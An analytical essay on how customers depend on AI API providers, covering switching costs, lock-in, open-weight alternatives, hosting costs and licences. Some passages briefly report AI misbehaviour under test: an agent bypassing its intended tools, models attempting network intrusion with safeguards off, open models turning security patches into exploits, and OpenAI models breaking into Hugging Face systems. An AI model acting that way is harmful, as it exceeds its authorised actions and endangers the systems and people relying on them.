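These comparisons are rough. A quarter of a million dollars may matter more to a chain of clinics than $1.5 million does to a company with revenue in the tens of billions. If computing power is scarce, the provider could sell the clinics' share to someone else and lose almost nothing. But a provider that cut off a tax ministry without good reason would alarm other governments, and it could lose far more in sales to them than the ministry was paying.

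Emerson lists four ways to even out a relationship. The weaker side can come to want the service less or find alternatives. It can also make itself more valuable to the stronger side, or leave the stronger side with fewer alternatives, for example by joining with other customers. He distinguishes these from changes that only make the stronger side's demands less painful. If the bank gets used to data terms it once resisted, it will still be no better able to refuse the next ones.

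Hirschman's step from unequal dependence to political influence is harder to defend. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) uses bargaining theory to show that the less dependent side does not automatically gain such influence. If the provider already charges the most the bank would pay, it must offer something in return, such as a lower price, to get the bank to lobby for it. Such influence requires a deal that leaves both sides better off than bargaining over price alone would, and that deal may or may not exist, whichever side is more dependent. Hirschman later doubted that trade brought as much influence as his book had implied.

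That argument assumes that the two sides have bargained until no other deal would suit them both better. Most API customers instead pay the same list price as everyone else, and the ministry's bill of $300,000 is far less than the $74 million it could lose. The provider, or a government able to give it orders, could still use the threat of that loss to demand something else.

### Lock-in, concentration and lost skills

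Lock-in means that switching is difficult, which is one part of dependence. Someone with years of chat history in a service they barely value may be unable to move it, but they could stop using the service and lose little. Dependence can also exist without lock-in. A Kinyarwanda speaker could switch from GPT-5.5 to an open-weight model in minutes but get much worse answers.

Market concentration is about how many companies sell a service and how much of the market each has. It affects dependence by limiting the alternatives, but the number of sellers doesn't show how much any one customer depends on its provider. The bank built its agents around one company's model, so it would have a problem even if fifty companies sold equally good ones. The clinics would be fairly safe with only two sellers, as long as the sellers' models were interchangeable and the two companies did not act together.

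Losing skills is a way of becoming dependent, because it worsens the outside option and slows any change. Switching providers does not solve the problem, since the ministry would still have nobody who could do the work or tell whether the new model was doing it well. It might not even notice if its current provider made the service worse.

Suppose the ministry had instead kept a small team and its old software, at a cost of $2 million a year. If the team could set up a replacement in one month for $4 million, a cut-off would cost the ministry $18 million: $8 million because the replacement is worth less, $4 million to switch and $6 million for the month without it. The team would reduce the loss by $56 million, so it would be worth its cost if the chance of a cut-off were above about 3.6 percent a year. A firm that can no longer do a task by hand has little reason to pay for such a backup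 if twenty suppliers offer the service on similar terms and the firm can still judge the results.

### When dependence is objectionable

An obvious objection is that all trade creates dependence. Baldwin finds this idea in Adam Smith, who explained how people who specialise come to rely on exchange. The Nairobi insurer relies on its landlord and its electricity company, and nobody thinks this is wrong. If renting a model is no different, API customers seem to have little to complain about.

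Political philosophers have the same difficulty with domination, roughly, being subject to someone else's unchecked power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes the problem of "cheap domination," in which a theory implies that domination is an unavoidable part of social life, so treating it as an injustice no longer makes sense. A useful theory has to pick out the relationships worth objecting to.

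*On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Blunt 2015) draws on the philosophers Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett to set out three conditions for domination. One side has more power than the other, the weaker side could leave only by accepting an unreasonably large loss, and it has no way to check how the stronger side uses its power. Dependence on an AI provider is objectionable when it meets all three. The clinics have little to complain about because they could leave in a day. The two men in the boat cannot leave, but neither has more power than the other, so the first condition is not met.

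The one-sided condition is disputed. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, quotes an earlier version of the encyclopedia entry that defined domination as an "unjust imbalance of power". Since its 2025 revision, the entry describes such imbalances only as typical of domination. The dispute matters less for API customers like the bank and the ministry, because their relationships with their providers are clearly unequal.

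The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives two accounts of arbitrary power. On the first, power is arbitrary unless effective rules that everyone concerned knows about control its use, and on the second, unless the people affected control it. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink, but his power is not arbitrary, because he is following her instructions.

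The insurer could hardly do without electricity, while its electricity supplier would barely miss one customer. But if a regulator limits prices and requires a good reason for cutting anyone off, the supplier cannot use this advantage as it likes. Competition can also protect customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that markets need not involve domination and may reduce it when they are well ordered.

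The standard example in this tradition is a slave whose master happens to leave him alone. He is better off than a slave with a cruel master, but he is not free, because the master could change his mind at any time. An API customer is in nothing like that position, but the same reasoning applies. A provider with a good record still has the power to treat the customer badly. On this view, the customer is more secure only if something limits that power or the customer becomes less dependent.

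An essay from Brookings, a Washington think tank, makes this kind of complaint about the position of African AI safety researchers. Developers alone decide which models to share and with whom, and one researcher said his requests for access met with scepticism. The essay concludes that reliance on shared models leaves African developers "at the will of model producers" and of the countries where those companies are based. It goes too far in applying this to models with downloadable weights, because a developer cannot take back a copy that a researcher already has, so the complaint fits API access better.

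The bank and the ministry would both lose far more than their providers and could not leave quickly. Whether they have a complaint depends on what limits the provider's power. If each had an enforceable right to a year's notice, its provider could no longer cut it off on a whim, and it could build a replacement while the old service was still running. Avoiding losses during the change would reduce the cost of a cut-off from $20 million to $11 million for the bank and from $74 million to $20 million for the ministry. The notice period would help little if a government ordered the provider to stop at once.

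## How hard it is to change provider

Changing provider can take anywhere from an afternoon to more than a year. A program that sends text to a model and gets text back needs a new API key, a few changed lines of code and some testing. A firm that has built agents, staff routines and security checks around one company's model has to redo much of that work. A customer's switching cost is what it must spend or lose to move. The higher that cost, the worse the current provider can treat the customer without losing its business.

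### Bargains first, higher prices later

According to Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), switching costs arise whenever a buyer makes an investment in its current seller that it would have to repeat for a new one. The investment may be time spent learning a product or the trouble of closing one account and opening another. Sellers can also create switching costs on purpose, as airlines do with frequent-flyer points.

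Suppose a customer's provider has an equally good rival that charges 10 a month. Moving to the rival would cost the customer 60 once, and the customer looks 12 months ahead. Leaving would cost 12 × 10 + 60 = 180 over the year, or 15 a month. The current provider can therefore charge up to 15 without losing the customer, although its service is worth no more than the rival's. In general:

**Highest price the customer will accept = rival's price + switching cost ÷ number of months considered**

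A customer who looks two years ahead would accept only 12.50, while one who looks three months ahead would accept 30.

Sellers compete to win new customers because a tied customer is valuable. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) describes the simplest case, in which two identical sellers compete for a new customer and neither can promise its future prices. If the service costs 10 a month to supply and the winner can charge 15 a month in the second year, it will earn 60 above cost that year. Each seller will therefore give up as much as 60 in the first year to win the customer, which lowers the price to 5 a month. Over the two years the customer pays 240, the same as at a steady 10 a month.

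Farrell and Klemperer think that switching costs more often raise prices overall, partly because sellers concentrate on their own customers and do not compete hard for their rivals'. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) showed that prices can even be as high as if the sellers had colluded. Much of this is theory, and in 2005 Klemperer found little convincing evidence from real markets on whether switching costs raise profits, although a few laboratory experiments suggested that they do.

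AI companies offer introductory bargains. When xAI launched its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, programmers could use it free in a popular coding app, and within a week it had a very large share of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Google also offered an introductory price for Gemini 4 Carbon.

The later price rises are harder to find. Demirer and colleagues report that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. In a typical week of their data, providers changed 1.8 percent of closed-model prices and 5.5 percent of open-model prices. A published price list discourages increases, because a provider that raises prices to exploit old customers also puts off new ones. Farrell and Klemperer expect such a seller to choose a compromise price. They expect a seller with many tied customers to choose a higher one, which leaves room for newcomers.

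Privately negotiated contracts lack this protection. The bank in the earlier example pays $1 million a year, would spend $8 million on switching, and would get $3 million less value a year from the replacement. If it looked only one year ahead, it would pay up to $12 million for that year rather than switch.

### What the customer has to redo

The table compares the Nairobi insurer's letter summaries with the bank's payment-checking agents, supposing that the bank has also fine-tuned a model.

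| | Insurer's summaries | Bank's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Adjust one short instruction | Revise instructions for many steps |
| Tests | Compare a sample of summaries | Rerun whole jobs, including rare and risky ones |
| Fine-tuned version | None | Train another from the saved examples |
| Tool connections | None | Reconnect the payment and loan systems |
| Stored memory | None, since each letter stands alone | Export what the provider allows and rebuild the rest |
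| Security approval | Short review of the new supplier | Full review, since the agents act on the bank's systems |
| Cloud spending commitment | Usually none | May have to keep paying the old cloud company |

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured the programming work in public software projects after a provider shut down the model they used. Projects that only sent prompts added a median of 6 lines of code. Those with agents or tools added 63, those that looked up documents for the model added 155, and those with a fine-tuned model added 693. In a smaller sample that two people checked by hand, the three complex kinds added between 224 and 411 lines, so the gap between simple and complex projects is more certain than the ranking of the complex ones. Most of these projects stayed with the same company, and moving to a different one would probably take more work. Lines of code also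 leave out most of the testing and all of the approvals.

The software company Verint moved a much larger service, which answers about 5.3 million customer-service questions a month, off Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku as that model neared retirement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company chose a replacement. Many models failed its internal checks on bias, licensing, cost or where customer data would go. Of the eleven that passed, two could not reliably produce the format the software needed, and several more were too slow or not clearly as accurate as the old model. Three people graded 146 answers by hand to find out how far Verint could trust its automatic tests.

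The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models, and attempts to tailor it brought no clear improvement. Regional availability mattered more than the prompt, because the most accurate candidate, a newer Claude model, was missing from three of the four regions outside the United States that Verint had to cover. The company chose Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for reading files. This left it with two models to maintain, but it expected answers that were at least as good, faster and less expensive. It can also reuse its hand-graded tests, so the next move should cost less. That matters because Verint has more than a dozen AI products and has had to replace its models about once a year.

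Moving a fine-tuned model is harder because an API customer never receives the tuned weights. The customer can keep its training examples, but it must pay to train another model on them and then test the result.

### Why agents are harder to move

A shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a firm connect a database or payment system once and use it with many agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 20 of 30 widely used agents supported MCP, but only 9 explicitly let users choose among models from different companies.

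A working connection does not guarantee that the new model will use it properly. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of one document-reading agent on three families of models, all reached through the same gateway, software that passes requests to different providers. The test found six failures, two of which produced no error message. In one of those two, the agent bypassed the tools it was supposed to use. Two failures disappeared when the researchers used OpenAI's own interface, so the gateway had caused some of the trouble. A bank that checked only whether the new model answered would have missed the silent failures.

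How easily customers can change provider depends partly on the agent they choose. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, finds that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rely on features specific to their makers' models or interfaces, while OpenHands and Aider use a common software layer that supports more than 100 models. The add-ons that firms write for their agents can also make switching harder. According to *Packaged, But Not Portable* (2026), few add-ons follow the shared packaging standard, and following it would not be enough to make them portable.

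Memory also makes it harder to change provider. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat history, and the personalisation that a service builds on it, among the things that do not move easily between providers. A long agent job also loses its caching discount when it moves. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports that sending a 200,000-token history to a new provider cost about 26 times as much as continuing with the old one. But storing a history of that length costs only $2 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, and the customer pays it once. The new provider in the experiment was cheaper than the old one when neither had the history stored.

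Getting approvals and retraining staff can take far longer than the technical work of changing provider. In February 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, as Ma (2026) reported in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*. Swapping the model on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon would need more than a month just to begin the change. In a story carried by Air Force Times, Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, told reporters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as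 long as the deadline. This is one executive's estimate, and few customers face checks as strict as the military's.

Large firms often promise to spend a fixed amount with a cloud company over several years in return for a discount, and models they buy through that cloud can count towards the total. A firm can then move from Claude to another model on the same cloud without penalty. If it moves to a provider outside that cloud, it may have to pay both the new provider and the cloud company. For example, a firm that has promised $1 million a year but now needs only $800,000 of the cloud company's services must still pay the other $200,000. Unlike the cost of retesting an agent, this cost involves no extra work, and the cloud company could waive it.

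The OECD expects switching to become harder as firms connect agents more deeply to their computer systems. Security worries could also push customers towards large companies that sell models and security products together. But agents may eventually do some of the migration work, which would lower the cost. In Kim's study, 43 percent of the code changes already credited an AI coding assistant as a co-author. An assistant can rewrite a prompt or an adapter quickly, but the bank's security team would still have to approve the new system.

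### How customers behave

Demirer and colleagues have the broadest evidence on what customers do. They combined usage figures from OpenRouter, which sells access to hundreds of models through a single API, with Microsoft's records of which firms used which models on its Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025.

On OpenRouter, the leading model usually held first place for only a few months. The ten most popular models of December 2025 handled about 60 percent of all tokens that month, up from about 30 percent in September and none in February, before any of them had come out. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year.

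This turnover shows that no company's lead was safe, but it doesn't show that customers were leaving, because the market was growing so fast that new use alone could have changed the ranking. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper by Lisk (2026), found that weekly use of the main models tripled from 3.2 trillion to 9.9 trillion tokens in six months. If every existing customer had stayed with their provider and all the added use had gone to one new company, that company would have finished with about two thirds of the market.

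New models also took little use from other companies' models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed. Grok Code Fast 1 grew very quickly without visibly reducing the use of its rivals. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* calls it surprising that older models often keep their users on a service where changing models is so easy. Trying a new model may be harder than it seems, or users may have built their software around the old one. The models may also be good at different things.

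In the Azure records, which have data on individual firms, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of those firms still used a single model for more than 90 percent of their usage, although a substantial share used a second model for at least 15 percent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were experimenting with other models rather than relying on several at once.

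These figures count models rather than providers, and nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's. A firm that used both GPT-4 and GPT-4o counted as using two models even if it had never tried another company's. The records also exclude models the firm bought elsewhere, such as Claude through Amazon. The rise from 25 to 50 percent is therefore poor evidence that firms were becoming less dependent on any one provider.

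Firms may use one model for most of their work whether switching is easy or hard. A firm that can switch easily has little reason to split its work among providers, so it may put everything on the best model and move when a better one appears. A locked-in firm may test a rival's model and like it, but still keep its main work where it is. Since both could have 90 percent of their use on one model, researchers would have to follow individual firms to see whether their main work moves when a rival overtakes their provider.

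Kim's study comes closer to that test, because every project in it had to change models anyway. Among those that named a replacement, 8 percent moved to another company, while 16 percent added a second provider. Projects that had broken when their old model shut down were no more likely than the rest to leave their provider. This suggests that customers rarely change providers even when staying also takes work. But many may have stayed because the old provider's newer model suited them, and small public projects may behave differently from large firms.

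OpenRouter's customers are unusual in the other direction, since they probably switch provider more readily than a bank or a ministry would. They are mostly app developers and young companies, nearly half of recent use was for programming, and they have chosen a service designed to make switching easy. Even they do not choose on price alone. Lisk estimates that a 10 percent price rise reduces use by about 8 percent, or by 11 percent under a different assumption about the size of the market.

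Customers can also stay with a provider because they are satisfied. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found that strong new open-weight models gained substantial use within weeks, but that some early users of a model stayed far longer than people who arrived later. They attribute this loyalty to a good match between the model and the user's task. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* instead attributes part of the higher price that customers pay for closed models to their wish to avoid switching. Its data also come from OpenRouter, where switching is easy, so reliability or quality seems a likelier explanation there.

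### What more competition can and cannot do

The number of developers on what the OECD calls the AI economic frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years. A developer is on this frontier if one of its models performs best at its price, and most stay there for only a few months. Cheap models can qualify, not just the strongest ones, so the bank may not have eight suitable replacements. The choice is narrower for particular kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues found that use for programming, health and marketing was about as concentrated as in a market with only two or three equal companies.

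More competition between providers can lower the 10 a month in the worked example, but not the 60 it costs to switch. Shared interfaces and aggregators such as OpenRouter are meant to reduce that switching cost. An aggregator handles billing and connections to many providers, and it can send a request to a fallback model if the first choice is down. In 2025 OpenRouter charged 5.5 percent on top of the models' prices. A customer spending 10 a month would pay 6.60 a year for this, which is cheap if it expects to switch often. But if the connection accounts for only 10 of the 60, the fee is worth paying to make switching easier only if the customer switches at least once every year and a half.

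Kim found that only 3 percent of projects already had a layer of software for swapping models, and another 4 percent added one while switching. Kim credits such layers with reducing the work, but projects that already had one added a median of 20 lines of code, compared with 8 for projects without one. The projects with a layer may have been more complex to begin with, so this comparison doesn't show whether the layer helped.

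An aggregator also adds another company that the customer depends on, and that company needs the developers' permission to sell their closed models.

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, sets rules for switching away from cloud services sold to customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Providers can require no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the transition within 30 days, or up to seven months if they can show that 30 days is technically unworkable. From January 12, 2027, they may no longer charge customers for switching, including for moving data out.

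Model APIs probably fall within the Act's broad definition of a cloud service, though lawmakers wrote it mainly with ordinary cloud computing in mind. The most useful right for an AI customer is to take its data away, which should include uploaded documents and training examples. The provider can withhold its trade secrets and intellectual property, so a customer is unlikely to get the weights of a closed model it has fine-tuned. The Act also allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, which leaves many cloud spending commitments in place. The strongest duty, to help a customer reach equivalent performance elsewhere, applies only to basic infrastructure such as rented servers. The Act cannot make a rival's model behave the same way, so the bank would still have to retest its agents. The insurer in Nairobi gets none of these rights unless its provider extends them to customers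 outside the EU.

### A new company in the same country

Most of the agents in the *AI Agent Index* rely mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are all American. Even a foreign customer that can switch freely among these models is still exposed to a US government order that covers all three companies.

Suppose each of two American providers has a 5 percent chance of ending its service to a customer in a given year, independently of the other, and there is a 2 percent chance that the government makes both stop. A customer with one provider has about a 6.9 percent chance of losing it. A customer with both has about a 2.2 percent chance of losing both, and nearly nine tenths of that risk comes from the government.

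A provider from another country would reduce that shared risk, but the OECD finds that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China. A customer that adds a Chinese API gains some protection from US government decisions but becomes exposed to those of the Chinese government. Verint's main model, Qwen, also comes from a Chinese company, but its weights are public, so Verint does not have to buy the service from Alibaba.

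## Open-weight models as an alternative

A customer able to run an open-weight model can switch to one if a closed provider raises its price or ends its service. That option limits what the provider can demand, even from customers who never switch. How much it protects them depends on how well open models work, what they cost to run and, over several years, whether developers keep releasing new ones.

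### How far behind they are

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, meaning the time since a closed model first matched the open model's current performance. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated from its general index of ability that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), have run their own tests. The table lists their results alongside others from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM models are Chinese.

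| Tested by | Open model | Kind of test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available | General | About 3 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available | General | 4 |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6, from release dates |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber security | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Best available | Furniture assembly, from photos | About 7 |
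| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber security | 6 to 7 |

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how a model will perform on a customer's own documents and problems.

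A short lag can also coincide with a large difference in ability. yaroslavvb (2026) calculates in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the highest-scoring closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

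Open-weight models lag the frontier by about half a year, and probably by longer on work unlike the public tests. The lag has not clearly grown or shrunk. AISI found that the cyber gap, previously between six and ten months, had narrowed, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose from three months to four.

### Kimi K3 on long jobs

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *Kimi K3*, the company acknowledges that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi guessed that the model was about six months behind. He also suspected that its benchmark scores overstated its practical performance, and noted that they all came from running it at maximum effort, which uses more tokens.

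Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test in which CAISI and AISI had K3 try to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the task once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not get that performance from them. Even so, a model that is only months behind can be much less likely to finish a long task, because a mistake at any step can end the attempt.

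*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) rates open models more highly. It argues that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in early 2025. Both views can be right, depending on the task. K3 would serve the Nairobi insurer well, since summarising a letter takes one step, but the bank would have to test whether K3 could complete its payment checks reliably.

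### A large discount that few customers take

Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87 percent less than closed models with the same score on a general index of ability, after adjusting for differences such as how much text a model can take in. Yet customers on OpenRouter mostly chose closed models. The researchers write in their introduction that open models' share of tokens was "consistently below 30%", but their chart shows it rising from 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then falling to 25 percent in December.

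According to MIT Sloan, the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that open models handled about 20 percent of tokens, although they reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance at release and cost 87 percent less to run. They estimated that moving customers to the best-value models would cut average spending by more than 70 percent and save about $25 billion a year worldwide. This estimate treats a cheaper open model with a better score as a full substitute, so any extra that customers paid for other benefits is counted as waste.

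The need for the best model explains little of why customers choose closed models over cheaper open ones. In December 2025, about 90% of the tokens in Demirer and colleagues' data went to models scoring 0.6 or less on the index, while the best model scored above 0.7. Many customers were therefore choosing mid-range closed models even though cheaper open ones had similar scores.

The discount may be smaller than it looks. If open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, an open model is not as good as a closed model with the same public score. The saving on a finished task can also be smaller than the price per token suggests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that, across seven benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 cost from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini as the most cost-competitive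 closed American model, so customers of more expensive closed models could save more.

Reliability is another plausible reason. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured companies that host open-weight models. Hosts of the same model charged similar prices but differed in speed, in how much text they accepted, and in how they reported errors. A host that returns an empty error message, or rejects a setting the customer's software relies on, can break an agent. Customers can avoid bad hosts, and Li and colleagues calculate that automatic selection would have cut the cost of one Qwen model by 38 percent compared with buying from its developer. They work for a company that measures and routes such traffic, so they have an interest in that result. Customers still have to choose and check hosts, which they don't have to do with a closed API.

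Habit explains the OpenRouter data less well, because the open models' share nearly doubled in seven months and then fell back to where it started over the next four. The market was growing fast, so much of this was probably new use, but the new use went to the latest attractive offer. Habit may matter more for software that already works. Li and colleagues found customers still using old Qwen and DeepSeek versions after newer ones came out.

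Trust is the hardest explanation to test. Demirer and colleagues suggest that customers may worry about privacy, unfamiliar brands or poor support, but usage records cannot separate these worries from real differences in quality. Verint chose a Qwen model after internal checks ruled out many others, which shows that a careful company can overcome these worries. The best-supported explanations are differences in quality that the scores miss and the extra work of finding a good host. Nagle and Yue's $25 billion is therefore better read as an upper limit on what customers could save.

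An alternative can restrain prices even when few customers use it. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon cost a third more, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs nearly three times as much. If Anthropic doubled the price of Opus, customers whose work K3 can do would have a strong reason to switch despite the effort. K3 puts much less pressure on the price of Fable, because some of Fable's customers need abilities that K3 lacks. Closed models are also cheap at the bottom of the market, where GPT-6 Luna costs one thirtieth as much as K3.

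### What it takes to run one

The weights of Moonshot AI's K3 are a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). They fit in the memory of one very large server, and Dell's catalogue page for the model lists a suitable machine with eight Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users at once.

Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a cluster of 100,000 chips work out to $30,000 to $50,000 and about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The table is based on $40,000 a chip, replacement after three years, electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and four engineers at $100,000 each. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip.

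| Yearly cost | One server (8 chips) | Recommended minimum (64 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $107,000 | $853,000 |
| Electricity | $16,000 | $126,000 |
| Staff | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| **Total** | **$523,000** | **$1,379,000** |

Running K3 in-house saves money only if the same work would cost more than this through an API. Suppose each of the insurer's letters is 1,000 tokens long and each summary takes 500 output tokens, including the reasoning K3 always writes out. At Moonshot's prices, each letter would cost 1.05 cents. The insurer would have to process about 360,000 letters a day to justify the 64-chip system, or about 136,000 for the single server. The insurer's chips would sit idle every night, while a hosting company can fill its machines with requests from thousands of customers.

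Smaller models need far less hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models released no more than a year earlier. The insurer could run one on a single office computer, but this would save little money, since GPT-6 Luna already summarises letters for almost nothing.

The better reasons for running a model in-house are to keep sensitive data on site, to work without the internet, or to prepare for a cut-off. No provider meters the tokens, so such use is also hard to tax. In the earlier invented example, the tax ministry would lose $74 million if its provider suddenly stopped. A $1.4 million system that kept most of the checks going would cost little compared with that loss, although the ministry would also need people who could judge the results. The chain of clinics would lose only $250,000, so the same system would not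 be worth its price.

### Renting an open model from abroad

An organisation too small to run its own machines can still rent an open-weight model from a cloud company. If a bank runs its agents on Moonshot's K3 through an American cloud company, Moonshot cannot change the model or switch it off, and the model would keep working if Moonshot went out of business. But the bank still depends on the cloud company and on the American government, which could order that company to stop serving the bank.

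An open-weight model makes it easier for the bank to change hosts, because another host can run the same weights and the bank could keep its prompts and most of its tests. It would still have to check for the differences between hosts that Li and colleagues found, and repeat its security review. In late 2025 Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open models with at least ten hosts each, while most closed models had only one. This choice of hosts protects the bank well against a dispute with a single company. It would help much less if the US government restricted every American cloud, because five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power. Buying K3 directly from Moonshot would not solve the problem either, since the bank would then depend on one Chinese company for both the model and the computers that run it.

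Using a host in its own country would reduce the bank's exposure further. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that small and middle-sized countries can realistically control where models run and who governs them. Such a country would still need foreign chips, but a chip embargo would stop it from expanding or replacing its machines, while a closed provider's withdrawal would end the service the same day.

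### Whether new models will keep coming

K3's licence makes local hosting harder. Willison reports that a company selling models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The threshold counts all their revenue, so a large Kenyan telephone company that wanted to host K3 for local businesses would need Moonshot's permission. Most of the seven hosts that offered K3 on OpenRouter in July charged the same price as Moonshot. The licence may discourage hosts from undercutting Moonshot, although Li and colleagues found that hosts often set prices close to the developer's anyway.

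Z.ai has also tightened its terms, though less severely. It released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, but the company's page for its newer flagship, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists the licence as "other". Under the new clause, quoted by Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, a hosting business whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion in any 12 months must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. That affects the giant cloud companies, but probably not the telephone company. Neither Moonshot's clause nor Z.ai's applies to a bank that runs the model only for itself. Brand and Lambert see leading Chinese developers becoming more restrictive while Google and Meta move to a permissive licence.

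Developers who give away weights need another source of income. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be counting on later gains. If they stop expecting those gains, they can stop publishing weights. Meta became known in AI for its open Llama models, but Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through API. VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* reports that Z.ai kept GLM-5 Turbo proprietary. Alibaba has moved the other way and published the weights of its largest Qwen model under its own licence. Licence clauses that require large hosting companies to negotiate with the developer may reduce competition now, but they also give the developer a way to earn money from the next open model.

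The Chinese government could also restrict releases. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, which should cover K3 and GLM-5.3. Open-source exports of the listed technologies would get simplified licensing, but the government could still refuse a licence. The draft does not cover foreign customers' access through websites, apps or APIs, so a Chinese company could find it easier to sell API access abroad than to publish weights, which would leave foreign users more dependent. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains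 in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Without new Chinese models, open-weight models would be a weaker alternative. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open-weight model, scored 56 on a test of command-line work, and the Chinese model K3 scored 88 on a newer version of the test, according to the companies' own results.

Nobody can recall weights that users have already downloaded, but those weights become outdated. A copy of K3 would summarise letters in 2030 as well as it does now, though it would lack information about events after its training, and rivals and attackers would have newer models. On Epoch AI's index, the top score among closed models rose by about 8 points between August 2025 and April 2026, as much as the average gap between open and closed models. If new open releases stopped and closed models kept improving at that pace, the gap would double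 in about nine months.

### The safety objection

Permanence is also the main argument against publishing weights, because the developer cannot cut off someone who misuses the model or stop users from training its safeguards away. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber attacks even with its safeguards in place. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

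In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, defends openness by arguing that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. When OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because criminals can change tactics faster than a hospital can respond.

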